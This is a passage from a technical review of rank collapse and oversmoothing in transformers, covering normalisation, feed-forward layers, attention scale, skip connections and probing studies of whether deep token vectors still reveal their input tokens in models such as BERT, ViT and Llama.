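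This argument is correct for the ordinary rank of X under the stated conditions. But one condition fails whenever the token vectors span all d dimensions, which can happen once a text has at least d tokens. Subtracting the means then lowers the rank from d to d − 1. RMSNorm, a simpler version of LayerNorm common in current language models, avoids this exception because it skips the subtraction.

Cirrincione makes a second claim, about affine rank, which is the number of dimensions that remain after subtracting one token's vector from all of them. Normalisation supposedly preserves this too, but a small example contradicts it. The vectors (1, −1, 0), (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (1, 0, −1) lie on a straight line, so their affine rank is 1, and they satisfy all of Cirrincione's conditions. Their means are already zero. After division by their standard deviations, they are approximately

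(1.22, −1.22, 0), (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), (1.22, 0, −1.22)

The middle vector is now longer than the average of the other two, so the three no longer lie on a line and their affine rank is 2. Normalising all vectors to the same length moves them onto a sphere, which bends a line into an arc. Normalisation can therefore change the number of dimensions in which tokens differ.

Wu and colleagues study where tokens end up after many layers of attention with normalisation. They prove that with orthogonal value matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, the tokens still converge exponentially to one point. This requires that every token can attend to every other, directly or through intermediate tokens, and that the initial token vectors are linearly independent. With a causal mask, the result holds if no two tokens start with a negative cosine similarity.

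With other value matrices the outcome can differ, as a two-token example shows. Let the first token attend only to itself and the second attend equally to both. A value matrix W then multiplies each vector, keeping its first coordinate and adding twice that coordinate to the second coordinate. The first token starts at (0, 1) and the second at (−0.5, −0.866).

1. Averaging moves the second token to (−0.25, 0.067).
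2. Multiplying by W gives (−0.25, −0.433), which points in the token's original direction but has half its length.
3. Normalisation doubles the length and returns the token to (−0.5, −0.866).

The first token does not move, so the two tokens always stay distinct. Without normalisation, the second token would stay at half its length, and the first token would pull it too strongly in the next layer. After three more layers it would be at about (−0.03, 0.63), moving towards (0, 1). The value matrix pushes the second token away from the first, and normalisation keeps that push strong enough.

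Wu and colleagues generalise this example, proving that a causal network with suitable weights has equilibria of every rank from one to full, with at least 2^k for each rank k. For a range of inputs, the tokens never approach rank one. The proof takes the tokens in order and assumes that those before each one have already settled. In simulations, the inputs that led to such equilibria covered a fairly small region. So a network with normalisation can avoid collapse, but is not guaranteed to.

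Cirrincione's result about ordinary rank is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result because Cirrincione counts the rank before and after a single normalisation step, while Wu and colleagues study the limit as the number of layers grows. In the two-token example, the vectors have rank two after any finite number of layers, with or without normalisation. Without normalisation, they keep getting closer together, and only their limit has rank one.

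Wu and colleagues found that adding normalisation to attention in randomly initialised BERT models kept the deviations well above zero, even after 128 layers. This rules out convergence to a single vector, but not rank collapse, because tokens split between two opposite points also have large deviations.

### Feed-forward layers

Dong and colleagues add feed-forward layers to their theorem using the Lipschitz constant, λ, which is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The bound stays the same except that λc replaces c. With c = 0.5 and an initial deviation of 1, the bound after four layers is 9 × 10⁻¹³ without feed-forward layers and about 11 million with λ = 3.

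A bound of 11 million no longer guarantees collapse, but it does not show that collapse is prevented or even slowed. The feed-forward layer might stretch distances by a factor of 3 only in directions in which the tokens do not differ, while bringing the actual tokens closer together. Dong and colleagues found in experiments that feed-forward layers counteract collapse, but the inequality alone does not establish this. They also warn that larger Lipschitz constants make a network more sensitive to small changes in its input and possibly harder to train.

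A feed-forward layer can raise the rank because it is non-linear. Suppose two tokens are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which lie on one line through the origin. A layer with two hidden units that compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), where x is a token's first coordinate, maps them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), raising the rank from one to two. However, two identical tokens stay identical because the layer applies the same function to both.

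Raising the rank is not the same as making tokens point in more different directions. For a feed-forward layer with random weights, no biases and the non-linearity max(0, x), Giorlandino and Goldt use a known formula for the new cosine similarity of two tokens with similarity ρ:

f(ρ) = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)) / π

This turns −1 into 0, as in the example, but also 0 into 0.32, 0.5 into 0.61 and 0.9 into 0.91. The output is higher than the input at every value below 1 because the hidden values cannot be negative, which gives all vectors a common component. Before training, such a layer therefore pushes tokens towards angle convergence even when it increases their rank. The skip connection around it weakens this effect.

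Dovonon and colleagues measured how each type of layer changed the effective rank in six trained image models and one trained language model. Attention lowered it in all seven. Feed-forward layers also lowered it in six, so they were not simply restoring what attention removed. Normalisation raised it in all seven. This does not contradict Cirrincione's proof that normalisation preserves rank, because shortening one very long token vector can raise the effective rank without adding a dimension.

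Cirrincione argues that feed-forward layers contribute mainly by creating new features, and that preventing collapse is secondary. In one layer with fixed attention weights, attention can only combine the token vectors and transform them linearly, while a feed-forward layer can treat positive and negative values differently. This is a good reason to need feed-forward layers, but they can still affect collapse because they change the similarities that the next attention layer uses.

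### Attention that is too even or too narrow

So far, the calculations for random weights have assumed uniform attention. Giorlandino and Goldt work out when that assumption holds and what happens otherwise. They draw the query and key weights at random and let the standard deviation of the attention scores be s√(log n) for a text of n tokens. In the limit of very long texts and very wide vectors, attention changes abruptly at

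s = √(2 / (q(q − p)))

When token vectors have standard length and are at right angles to one another, q is 1 and p is 0, so the critical value is √2, about 1.41. In a text of 1,024 tokens, this corresponds to scores with a standard deviation of 3.7.

Below the critical value, each token spreads its attention so widely that all tokens receive almost the same average. This leads to rank collapse unless a skip connection carries the old vectors forward. Above it, each token attends to only a few others, however long the text is. At twice the critical value, the squares of a token's attention weights add up to 0.5, as they would if it split its attention equally between two tokens. Attention then raises a cosine similarity of 0.2 between tokens to 0.33 instead of 1.

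Attention above the critical value therefore preserves differences between tokens, but the random weights determine which tokens it attends to, regardless of meaning. This second problem is called entropy collapse because the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how widely they are spread, becomes very low. Skip connections do not correct it. When Giorlandino and Goldt trained a one-layer transformer to fill in masked words, it learned useful attention patterns if its initial weights were small. With large initial weights, attention soon narrowed further and the model learned poorly.

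They conclude that a network should start with small query and key weights and strong skip connections. The required strength of the skip connections depends on the depth, but the critical scale for the weights does not. For texts of realistic length, the transition is gradual and begins at about half that scale. For a BERT-style network with 60 layers, they mapped which combinations should be trainable and then trained two from each region on simple children's stories. As predicted, the networks that started in either form of collapse failed to train.

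When the weights are below the critical value, the gradients of the query and key weights vanish as texts get longer, even if the tokens are still distinct. Training can still start because the token embeddings receive a gradient through the skip connections in the first step. The resulting update changes the regular arrangement of token vectors that the vanishing-gradient result depends on.

The same theory shows why the placement of normalisation matters. The following figures are again for attention and skip connections alone, with q = 1 and p = 0.1. Under Post-LN, rescaling the vectors after each sum leaves their cosine similarity unchanged, so it still reaches 0.998 after 12 layers. Under Pre-LN, attention receives vectors of standard length and can add only a limited common part, while the vectors on the main path keep growing, so the similarity reaches only 0.89 after 12 layers. Its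 distance from 1 roughly halves with each layer under Post-LN but shrinks only in proportion to 1/depth under Pre-LN. Giorlandino and Goldt find that collapse also happens much later under Pre-LN in the complete layer.

The factor 1 + h·a also describes the collapse in width that Nait Saada and colleagues found in long texts. There, a is 1 for the uniform part and close to 0 for everything else, so with a skip connection each layer multiplies the common vector by 1 + h and leaves the differences almost unchanged. Nait Saada and colleagues propose removing the outlying eigenvalue of 1, and explain several earlier modifications of attention as indirect ways of removing it.

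One way to remove it is to subtract the average over all positions from attention's output. The uniform part then also has a = 0, so attention no longer amplifies what the tokens have in common. Giorlandino and Goldt tried this in a 30-layer BERT-style network, which trained in settings where ordinary attention failed. They describe the result as preliminary. A decoder would need a different average, because the mean over the whole text includes later tokens.

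Their theory also applies less directly to decoders. The first tokens of a text can attend to only a few others, so q and p alone no longer describe the whole set of vectors. They expect collapse in a long text only among the later tokens, whose vectors can become almost alike while the early ones stay distinct.

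## Whether trained models become more uniform with depth

Whether a transformer collapses depends on its weights, so trained models have to be measured. Dong and colleagues measured BERT, ALBERT and XLNet both with and without their skip connections. In the complete models, the relative deviations did not vanish, either before or after training. Adding only the feed-forward layers to attention made no visible difference, though Dong and colleagues expect these layers to slow the collapse after retraining.

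"Attention Is Not All You Need" also tested whether trained transformers rely mostly on short paths. After training small six-layer networks on three tasks, it computed the output from randomly chosen paths of one length at a time. Paths through a single head reached an accuracy above 0.8 at memorising labels, 0.6 at sorting letters and 0.65 at finding which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. Long paths did little better than guessing. All three tasks require a separate answer for each token, so a path that makes the tokens alike is bound to do badly. Long paths may still be useful in the full network, since a path that predicts poorly alone may correct the others.

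### Image models and a compact BERT

By 2021, several groups had reported that token vectors grow more alike with depth, even in 12-layer networks. *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2022) was an early study of the effect in BERT. According to Dovonon and colleagues, it traces oversmoothing to the parameters of layer normalisation, and its analysis seems to imply that oversmoothing would not occur without normalisation.

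Dovonon and colleagues measured all three kinds of collapse, layer by layer, in models that earlier papers on oversmoothing had used. Most were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The results differed between models:

- In four models trained on ImageNet (ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-B and DeiT3-L), the ratio of deviation to mean and the cosine similarity moved towards collapse with depth. The effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models and fell further in the deeper ones.
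- In ViT-Ti, a small model trained on CIFAR100, all three measures moved away from collapse.
- In Crammed BERT, a compact BERT trained for at most 24 hours, they went back and forth.

Models with the same architecture can differ in whether their tokens become more similar with depth. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, trained a ViT-B on ImageNet and found that the cosine similarity between tokens within an image stayed low at every layer. They used a newer training recipe that randomly skips layers, which may be part of the reason. Dovonon and colleagues found rising similarity in a larger model from the family that introduced this recipe, so the recipe alone does not explain the difference.

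Dovonon and colleagues compared layer types on effective rank, as mentioned earlier, and also on the other two metrics. The table gives some of their results for the seven models with ordinary weights.

| Model | Effective rank: normalisation | Effective rank: attention | Effective rank: feed-forward | Cosine similarity: attention | Deviation-to-mean ratio: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | +0.6 | −0.2 | +5.2 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
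| ViT-S | +15.0 | −15.5 | −13.4 | +0.13 | −0.12 |
| ViT-B | +10.4 | −10.2 | −10.3 | +0.16 | −0.54 |
| DeiT-B | +12.4 | −14.3 | −8.8 | +0.19 | −0.96 |
| ViT-L | +17.7 | −18.7 | −17.3 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| DeiT3-L | +19.2 | −16.9 | −21.1 | +0.21 | −1.01 |
| Crammed BERT | +6.1 | −5.9 | −6.5 | +0.26 | +0.99 |

Attention also raises the cosine similarity in every model. ViT-Ti is the only model whose feed-forward layers raise the effective rank. Attention hardly lowers the effective rank in ViT-Ti, which fits that model's move away from collapse.

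The large changes in effective rank nearly cancel within a layer in most of the models. Each layer normalises twice, so the changes in ViT-B add up to 10.4 + 10.4 − 10.2 − 10.3, or about +0.3. This may be because these are Pre-LN models, where the normalised vectors go only into the sublayer. Normalisation raises the rank of that input, and the skip connection then brings back the unnormalised vectors, which have lower rank. If so, much of the fall in the attention column comes from returning to the main path rather than from averaging.

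The metrics can also give conflicting results. In Crammed BERT, attention makes the tokens more alike by cosine similarity but less alike by the ratio of deviation to mean. This can happen if the vectors turn towards a common direction while their lengths become less equal. Normalisation has the opposite effect in this model, lowering the cosine similarity by 0.27 and the ratio by 0.92. Shi and colleagues used a form of input convergence, which the ratio measures, so their suspicion of normalisation is compatible with the rise in effective rank.

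Six other models had the sign of their value weights restricted, as described in the previous section. Normalisation raised the effective rank in all six, and attention lowered it in four. The two exceptions were a ViT-Ti with negative eigenvalues, for which the theory predicts less smoothing, and a ViT-S with positive eigenvalues, for which it predicts more.

The eigenvalues of ordinary trained models are an equally poor guide to smoothing. They skew negative in the vision models and are symmetric around zero in the language models, which suggests that the vision models should smooth less. Yet the ImageNet models move towards collapse. This is consistent with the theory, because a few positive eigenvalues can outweigh many negative ones.

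### Llama models

Some evidence for decoders comes from Llama, Meta's family of open-weight language models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites a finding by Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) that the cosine similarity between tokens of the same prompt rises over Llama's layers. The 2026 paper also compares the last token's vector across different prompts, which gives a useful baseline because attention cannot mix tokens from separate prompts. The average cosine similarity is about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia. These values hardly change with depth across the layers measured, which exclude the final one.

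If token similarity within prompts rose because of a component that all texts share, the similarity between prompts should rise too. It does not, so tokens of the same prompt probably become alike in a way specific to that prompt. However, this inference combines two studies, and the last token of a prompt may not be typical of the rest.

*OrthoRank* (2025) suggests that whether tokens become more similar with depth depends on which tokens are compared. It covers five models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across layers, tokens at various positions become more similar to the first token, the attention sink. Their similarity to the token at position 50 shows no consistent trend.

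The first result looks like the start of what would happen in a decoder made only of attention, where all tokens would converge to the first one, but a moderate rise in similarity to the first token is also compatible with tokens that remain distinct. When two vectors each have a cosine of c with a third, their cosine with each other is at least 2c² − 1. At c = 0.9 this minimum is 0.62, so tokens that close to the first token's direction must also be close to one another. At c = 0.5 it is only −0.5, so the two vectors can still be 120 degrees apart. *OrthoRank* compares only a few positions, so its curves can't replace an average over the whole text.

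### Late layers with nearly rank-one attention

In *When Attention Collapses*, Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) report a collapse in trained decoders, but they measure it in the attention matrix A, not in the token vectors. They ran 100 excerpts of 100 tokens through GPT-2 models with 24, 36 and 48 layers. For each head, they counted how many of A's largest singular values are needed for their squares to reach 90% of the sum of all the squared singular values. They averaged this count over the excerpts and recorded the highest average among the heads in each layer.

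In many of the deeper layers, even the highest count was close to 1. In a 12-layer GPT-2 trained for the study, the highest count averaged 8.4 over the first four layers, 9.5 over the middle four and 1.2 over the last four. The study also reports collapsed attention in newer models, including LLaMA-3 8B and Falcon-7B.

Sanyal and colleagues interpret these matrices as near-uniform averaging over the text, but a causal mask makes that unlikely. Under uniform attention, token i gives a weight of 1/i to each of the first i tokens, so row i adds 1/i to the sum of squared weights. For 100 tokens, that sum is 5.19. Hardy's inequality for running averages limits the square of the first singular value to 4, or 77% of the sum, so uniform attention would have a count of at least 2.

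A count of 1 is consistent with heads in which almost every token attends to the same early token, as with an attention sink. Such heads affect the token vectors very differently from uniform averaging, which would bring the whole text into every vector. A head fixed on a sink adds nearly the same vector to every token, and that vector is very short if the sink's value vector is close to zero. Nearly rank-one attention in late layers may therefore mean that mixing has almost stopped. Because of the skip connection, it is not evidence that the tokens have become alike.

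Sanyal and colleagues call these layers "lazy" and tested whether they contain anything useful. They built three four-layer models from the first, middle and last four layers of their 12-layer GPT-2 and trained each one further. The model built from the last four did about as well as one with random weights. This is a harsh test, because those layers had been trained on the output of the eight before them and now received the embeddings directly.

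In a second, more convincing experiment, a smaller network started with early layers copied from a large model, then was trained and given more layers where needed. A 24-layer version of the largest GPT-2 reached the same validation loss as the full 48-layer model in the same number of training steps. This doesn't show which of the original layers were idle.

### Very deep networks before training

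All the models discussed so far trained successfully, so they are a selective sample. A network that collapses at the start of training may never learn anything, leaving no trained model to measure.

Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Why "classic" Transformers are shallow and how to make them go deep*, studied such networks. They built BERT and ALBERT with 100 layers and left the weights at their random starting values. Besides cosine similarity, they tracked

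t = ‖M‖² / ‖X‖²

where M is the matrix that repeats the mean token vector in every row and X holds the token vectors. This is the mean's share of the total squared size, and it equals 1 only if all tokens are identical. Both measures rose to 1 along almost the same curve. At t = 0.99, the ratio of deviation to mean is 0.1, but as Yu and Zhang point out, X can still have full rank.

They also proved that attention with a skip connection raises t on average when the value weights are random. The distance from t to 1 shrinks by a constant factor per layer, and this factor approaches one half under standard settings. The calculation for Post-LN networks in the previous section gave the same rate.

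In the 100-layer BERT, the overall gradient stayed roughly constant throughout the network. Yu and Zhang therefore blame token similarity rather than vanishing gradients for the failure of very deep networks of the original design. But the two explanations are compatible, because the overall gradient can look normal while almost none of it reaches the query and key weights. Noci and colleagues predicted that this would happen when tokens become alike.

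Yu and Zhang propose removing the excess similarity directly, without weakening attention. In the journal version, *Why "Classic" Transformers Are Shallow and A Depth-Enabling Technique* (2026), they call their tests small-scale proofs of concept. Their work does not show that trained models of ordinary depth collapse, but it may help explain why designers moved away from the original layout for deep networks.

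### Collapse during training

A network can also collapse after training has begun. Trochelmann and colleagues observed this in a 12-layer Post-LN decoder with a learning rate of 0.01. Early in training, the variance of the token vectors and their average cosine similarity both rose, and then the run diverged. Multiplying each sublayer's output by a small enough factor (they tried factors as small as 1/24) reversed both changes before the run failed. In their comparison of designs, ordinary Post-LN worked best at a learning rate of 0.0005, a twentieth of the rate in the failed run.

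*Force without transmission* (October 2026) tested whether a collapse can be repaired, in an experiment with weakened skip connections. It used Pre-LN decoders with 12 or 24 layers, about 9 or 11 million parameters, and vectors of 128 numbers. The skip connection in every sublayer was multiplied by a factor α, which stayed at its normal value of 1 for the first 1,500 training steps, then fell gradually to 0.02 by step 3,000.

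The metric was the stable rank of the last layer's token vectors after subtracting their mean. Healthy networks had a value of nearly 8, and anything below 1.5 counted as collapsed. Tokens can still be easy to tell apart when the rank is low, so the loss is better evidence that they had lost their content. It rose to between 7.55 and 7.63, almost the 7.64 of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

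Of ten collapsed networks, two recovered by themselves before treatment. The other eight provided copies for each of the following treatments.

| Treatment | Networks whose rank recovered |
|---|---|
| No treatment, α kept at 0.02 | 0 of 8 |
| Extra loss that weakens as the rank nears 1, at normal or fourfold strength | 0 of 8 each |
| Extra loss that keeps its strength, at normal or fourfold strength | 0 of 8 each |
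| Extra loss on the cosine similarity of tokens | 0 of 8 |
| α set to 0.1 | 2 of 8 |
| α set to 0.3 | 7 of 8 |
| α set to 0.6 | 8 of 8 |
| α raised gradually back to 1 | 8 of 8 |

The extra losses failed even though the constant-strength version produced a gradient about 9% as large as the main loss did. In 17 of the 18 collapsed networks, counting a replication, the query and key weights received almost no gradient from the main loss in any layer. This matches Noci and colleagues' prediction. Setting α to 1 increased the query and key gradient by a factor of at least about ten million before any weight had changed.

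Reversing the collapse required a much stronger skip connection than the one at which it began. The networks collapsed when α fell to 0.02 to 0.03. When α was gradually raised again, the 12-layer networks recovered at values between 0.25 and 0.97, and the 24-layer networks only at 1. Waiting also made recovery harder. Four of the five 24-layer networks recovered when α was raised to 0.3 immediately, but none did when it was raised 500 steps later. The networks that recovered after their skip connections were restored still ended with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 higher than that of healthy ones, perhaps partly because they had lost training time.

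We can infer little about ordinary models from this collapse, because their α is 1, fifty times the value that caused it. Every 12-layer network in the calibration runs kept its rank even at an α of 0.03. The previous section's attempts to cause a collapse with normal skip connections failed in all 24 runs.

Ordinary networks can nevertheless lose rank temporarily. In 24 of 26 healthy control runs, the stable rank fell below 1.5 during the first 160 steps, but all the networks were well above that level by step 550. A sudden increase in the learning rate had a similar effect on healthy 24-layer networks. After 200 steps at 16 times the normal rate, the rank had dropped below the threshold in all eight networks, but it recovered without intervention within about 3,500 steps. After a burst at 32 times the normal rate, the rank was still rising when the experiment ended after 4,000 steps.

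A measurement from early in training may therefore reflect a temporary state. The eight networks whose rank recovered after the burst still had a loss 0.86 to 1.04 higher than copies trained without it, so a recovered rank does not mean that the model has recovered.

### When smoothing helps

Smoothing may be useful. When a model labels a whole image, differences between the image's patches may be noise that averaging could help remove. Zhang and Papyan cite a similar argument about graph neural networks by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), who separate a useful denoising effect from a harmful mixing effect. Smoothing becomes a problem when the mixing outweighs the denoising.

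Zhang and Papyan gave transformers a more direct way to smooth. An ordinary head passes on a weighted average of the tokens. Their Laplacian head passes on the difference between each token and that average, so with a single head the update becomes

X′ = X + (I − A) X W

where I is the identity matrix. The learned matrix W determines whether the head adds this difference to the token or subtracts it. In terms of the earlier eigenvalue calculation, each part of the token vectors grows by a factor of 1 + h(1 − a) per layer instead of 1 + h·a. The uniform part has a = 1 and stays as it is. For a non-uniform part with a = 0.2, a value of h = −0.5 gives a factor of 0.6, so only 0.2% of it remains after 12 layers. With h = 0.5 the factor is 1.4, and the differences grow. An ordinary head can only change the differences along with what the tokens share, whereas a Laplacian head can change them alone.

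They replaced some or all of the heads in several kinds of model and trained each version with the same recipe.

| Model and test | Ordinary heads | Best result | All heads Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR100 accuracy | 75.12% | 77.04% (12 of 12 heads) | 77.04% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet accuracy | 81.45% | 82.73% (3 of 12 heads) | 82.32% |
| ViT-S trained without labels, segmentation score | 30.27 | 32.11 (3 of 6 heads) | 30.04 |
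| Language model with 1.45 billion parameters, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.6850 | 0.6790 (15 of 15 heads) | 0.6790 |

Two smaller language models, with 135 and 477 million parameters, also did best with only Laplacian heads. The language modelling gains are small, at 0.4% to 0.9% of the baseline, but appear at all three sizes.

The modified models did smooth more. Among the ImageNet models, cosine similarity within an image rose more steeply with depth in those with more Laplacian heads. In the language models, fewer directions accounted for 99% of the variance in a text's token vectors. Zhang and Papyan did not expect a full collapse in the language models, because the model has to predict a different next word from each token.

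Stronger smoothing and better results occurred together, and the paper concludes that the smoothing improved the representations. But the new heads also change how the model learns, and no experiment separates the two effects. More smoothing also did not always improve results. In the settings shown in the table, ImageNet accuracy peaked with three Laplacian heads, even though adding more of them smoothed the tokens further. In the segmentation test, which requires the model to distinguish parts of an image, using only Laplacian heads gave a slightly lower average score than using none.

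The smoothing also changed how the vectors grouped. In a ViT-B trained on CIFAR10, the patches had no clear grouping with ordinary heads but formed separate clusters by image class when all heads were Laplacian. A patch of sky and a patch of wing from pictures of aeroplanes could then end up in the same cluster. In the language models, vectors that precede the same next token became easier to separate from the rest. Labelling such clusters by their input patches or words would miss the image class or next token that their members share.

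## Whether a later vector still reveals its input token

Suppose we have a vector from layer 12 and want to know which word of "The bank raised rates" it started from. We could compare it with the four input vectors and pick the nearest. Or we could first use many other texts to learn a map from layer-12 vectors to input vectors, apply that map to our vector, and then pick the nearest input.

Direct lookup and a trained map can disagree about whether a vector still identifies its input token. If two tokens start as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a layer swaps the coordinates of every vector, direct lookup gets both tokens wrong, but a trained map can swap the coordinates back and get both right. They disagree because direct lookup tests whether the input token still dominates the vector, while a trained map tests whether a simple calculation can recover the token.

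### Two lookups in BERT

Brunner and colleagues ran both tests on the 12-layer BERT, with the same paraphrase texts they had used to measure mixing. For a token vector h, the guess is

the token j of the same text whose input vector xⱼ is nearest to hG

where G is a 768-by-768 table of learned numbers. For direct lookup, G is the identity matrix and changes nothing. They trained a separate G for each layer on 70% of the texts and tested it on texts it had never seen.

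Direct lookup worked well up to about layer 4, after which its accuracy fell steadily. With the linear map and cosine similarity, 93% of the tokens were still identifiable at the last layer. A small non-linear network did no better. Cosine similarity gave better results than Euclidean distance, which led Brunner and colleagues to conjecture that BERT stores a token's identity mostly in the direction of its vector rather than its length.

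Each map was also tested on layers it had not been trained on. The map from layer 1 got worse quickly with depth and fell below 70% at layers 11 and 12. The map from layer 12 scored 94% on its own layer and did even better on nearly every earlier one.

Skip connections may explain this asymmetry. Leaving normalisation aside, a vector at layer 12 is the input vector plus everything the 12 layers have added. A map trained at layer 12 has to learn to ignore all these additions. When it is applied at layer 3, it has less to ignore because most of them have not been made yet. A map trained at layer 1 is less accurate at later layers because its training vectors did not contain the later additions.

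Layer 12 seems to be a special case, because even the map from layer 11 suddenly loses accuracy there. Brunner and colleagues suspect that this is caused by BERT's sentence-pair task, which uses only the classification token's final vector. When they fine-tuned BERT on two other tasks that use only this token, Euclidean distance became much worse at matching vectors across the last layer, but cosine similarity worked almost as well as before.

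### What the lookup needs to know

The lookup that reached 93% chooses only among the tokens of one text, 58 on average, which is easier than choosing from BERT's whole vocabulary of roughly 30,000 tokens. Picking one of 58 tokens takes about 6 bits of information, while picking one of 30,000 takes about 15. A vector that encodes only "some financial institution" is enough to identify "bank" among the tokens of our example sentence, but not in the whole vocabulary.

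The other difficulty is that the input vector xⱼ, which the map has to recover, contains a position part and a sentence part as well as the word part, and no two candidates in a text share a position. In principle, a vector that had lost its word completely but kept its exact position could therefore score 100%. If the vector indicates its position only to within three places, at most seven candidates remain, and a little information about the word is usually enough to identify the right one.

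Brunner and colleagues reply that position cannot be the whole explanation. They cite Lin, Tan and Frank, who found in 2019 that BERT discards much of its information about position after layer 3, while the tokens stay identifiable through the last layer. But that still leaves some position information, and the lookup doesn't need much.

Another of their experiments supports the reply better, although they did not design it for this purpose. They trained maps to recover the input vectors of neighbouring tokens, up to three places to the left or right. The maps recovered neighbours far less often than the token itself, and their success fell with depth. If late vectors revealed little besides position, neighbours should be almost as easy to recover as the token itself. This is because the texts have at most 92 positions and the vectors have 768 dimensions, so a linear map should normally be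 able to turn every position part into the next one. Position alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 93%. It could still contribute, because a lookup of the token itself can combine position with what is left of the word.

The texts suggest that the word alone isn't the source either. Each text is a pair of sentences, often with nearly the same meaning. In the pair about the company's growth strategy, 15 of the 19 tokens in the second sentence also occur in the first. The input vectors of the two copies of "strategy" have the same word part, so they differ only in their position and sentence parts. Only 27 of the pair's 44 tokens are distinct. A lookup that recovered only the word, but always correctly, would have to pick between copies at random and would get about 60% of the tokens right. If it also recovered which sentence each token came from, it would get about 95% right.

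If most pairs are this repetitive, a score of 93% requires only the word and its approximate position, which is compatible with Lin's finding. The score would then measure how well a vector reveals its place in a text, and the share of tokens whose word alone could be read from the vector would remain unknown. Measuring that share would require using the word parts alone as targets and searching the whole vocabulary.

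### Searching the whole vocabulary

Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) searched the whole vocabulary in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, but they did not use a trained map and examined only one text in detail. Their model was a BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each position in a review, they listed the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity with the vector at each layer.

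For the vector at "ashamed", the nearest token was "ashamed" itself up to layer 9, followed in most layers by words such as "embarrassed" and "shame". At layer 10, the separator token came first and "ashamed" second. By layer 11, "ashamed" was no longer among the five nearest tokens, and at layer 12 the five nearest were the separator, "2005", "courses", "1985" and "productive". At the last layer, the nearest token for a large part of the review was one unrelated word, "scenery".

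So many identical matches suggest that the last-layer vectors share a large common component, which can dominate a cosine lookup. Centring the vectors first might have recovered some of the words. Fine-tuning is also a likely cause, because this model's output depends only on the classification token's final vector, and that training does not reward preserving word information at the other positions.

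The main experiment measured how far a small change in the input spreads. Conti and colleagues replaced one token at a time with the token whose embedding was most similar, and selected the five replacements in each review that changed the input least. These were mostly punctuation marks and numbers. They measured the Euclidean distance between the vectors of the original and the altered review at every layer. Across 500 reviews, this distance grew with depth, except at the last layer.

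They interpret the growth as a sign that deeper layers increasingly mix the input. But a growing distance also means that the two reviews remain distinguishable, so by itself it is not evidence that information about the replaced token has been lost. The distance covers the whole review, so it cannot show whether the change stayed at one position or spread to others.

### Early loss in Llama

The best evidence on decoders comes from a test that uses a trained map and searches the whole vocabulary. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which have vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. For every layer, they trained linear probes, which map a token vector to a score for each token in the vocabulary. Separate probes predicted the current token, the next token, and the tokens one,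 two and three places back. The targets are tokens, with no position component that could make the match easier, so this test avoids both problems with the BERT lookup.

The probes were trained on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and tested on 273,000 others. In Llama-2-7b, their accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually over the layers, while their accuracy for the next token rose.

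At certain positions, the loss is much sharper than this average. Llama-2-7b splits the word "northeastern" into the four tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At a last token like "astern", the probes' accuracy for the current token and the ones before it typically drops steeply within the first few layers. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. They found it at the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia, of named entities in the same articles, and of the subjects in 5,063 factual prompts that the model had completed correctly. Accuracy declined much less at the first and middle tokens of these subjects. For nearly all single-token subjects, the previous token remained readable.

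The causal mask helps explain why the loss occurs at the end of a word or name. In "Star Wars", the vector at "Star" cannot contain anything about "Wars", so "Wars" is the first position where the model can represent the films. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model combines the pieces there into one unit of meaning and overwrites the separate tokens in the process. This fits earlier research, which found that Llama-like models gather facts about a subject at its last token.

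"Erasure" may be too strong a word, though, because the evidence comes from one linear probe per layer, trained mostly on other kinds of token. If the model stored "Wars" in a different form after recognising the name, this general probe would miss it, but a probe trained only on the ends of names might recover it. Feucht and colleagues checked that the test phrases appeared in their training data about as often as other phrases, but this doesn't rule out a change of form. Even if no linear probe can recover the token from a vector, that vector can still differ from the vector of any other input.

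Erasure is a poor way to detect words in a particular text. Feucht and colleagues scored stretches of text by how much the probes' confidence in their tokens fell between layers 1 and 9, then collected the highest-scoring stretches. In Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the collected stretches were multi-token words or named entities for Llama-2-7b, but only 5% were for Llama-3-8b. The method also missed more than 98% of the words and names in the articles. Feucht and colleagues think that Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary already includes many more whole words, may combine larger phrases instead, such as "gold medalists".

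### What the training objective preserves

BERT and Llama differ in architecture, size and training data, so comparing them cannot show why one keeps its input token longer than the other. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, avoided most of these differences by training six-layer transformers with the same width, starting weights and English sentences on three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in masked words, and translating into German. For translation, they examined only the encoder, which reads the English sentence.

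To estimate how much a vector reveals about its token, they used clustering. They collected the vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens at each layer, and sorted them into 10,000 groups with k-means. They then computed the mutual information between group and token,

I(group; token) = H(token) − H(token | group)

where H is the entropy, or average uncertainty, in bits. If every group contained only one kind of token, the group would remove all uncertainty about the token. If every group contained the same mixture of tokens, the mutual information would be zero.

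| Training task | What the model needs from the final vector at "bank" | Information about the input token, by depth |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word | a prediction of "raised" | falls steadily |
| Fill in masked words | "bank" itself, or the word that belongs there | falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
| Translate | material for translating "bank" | falls slightly |

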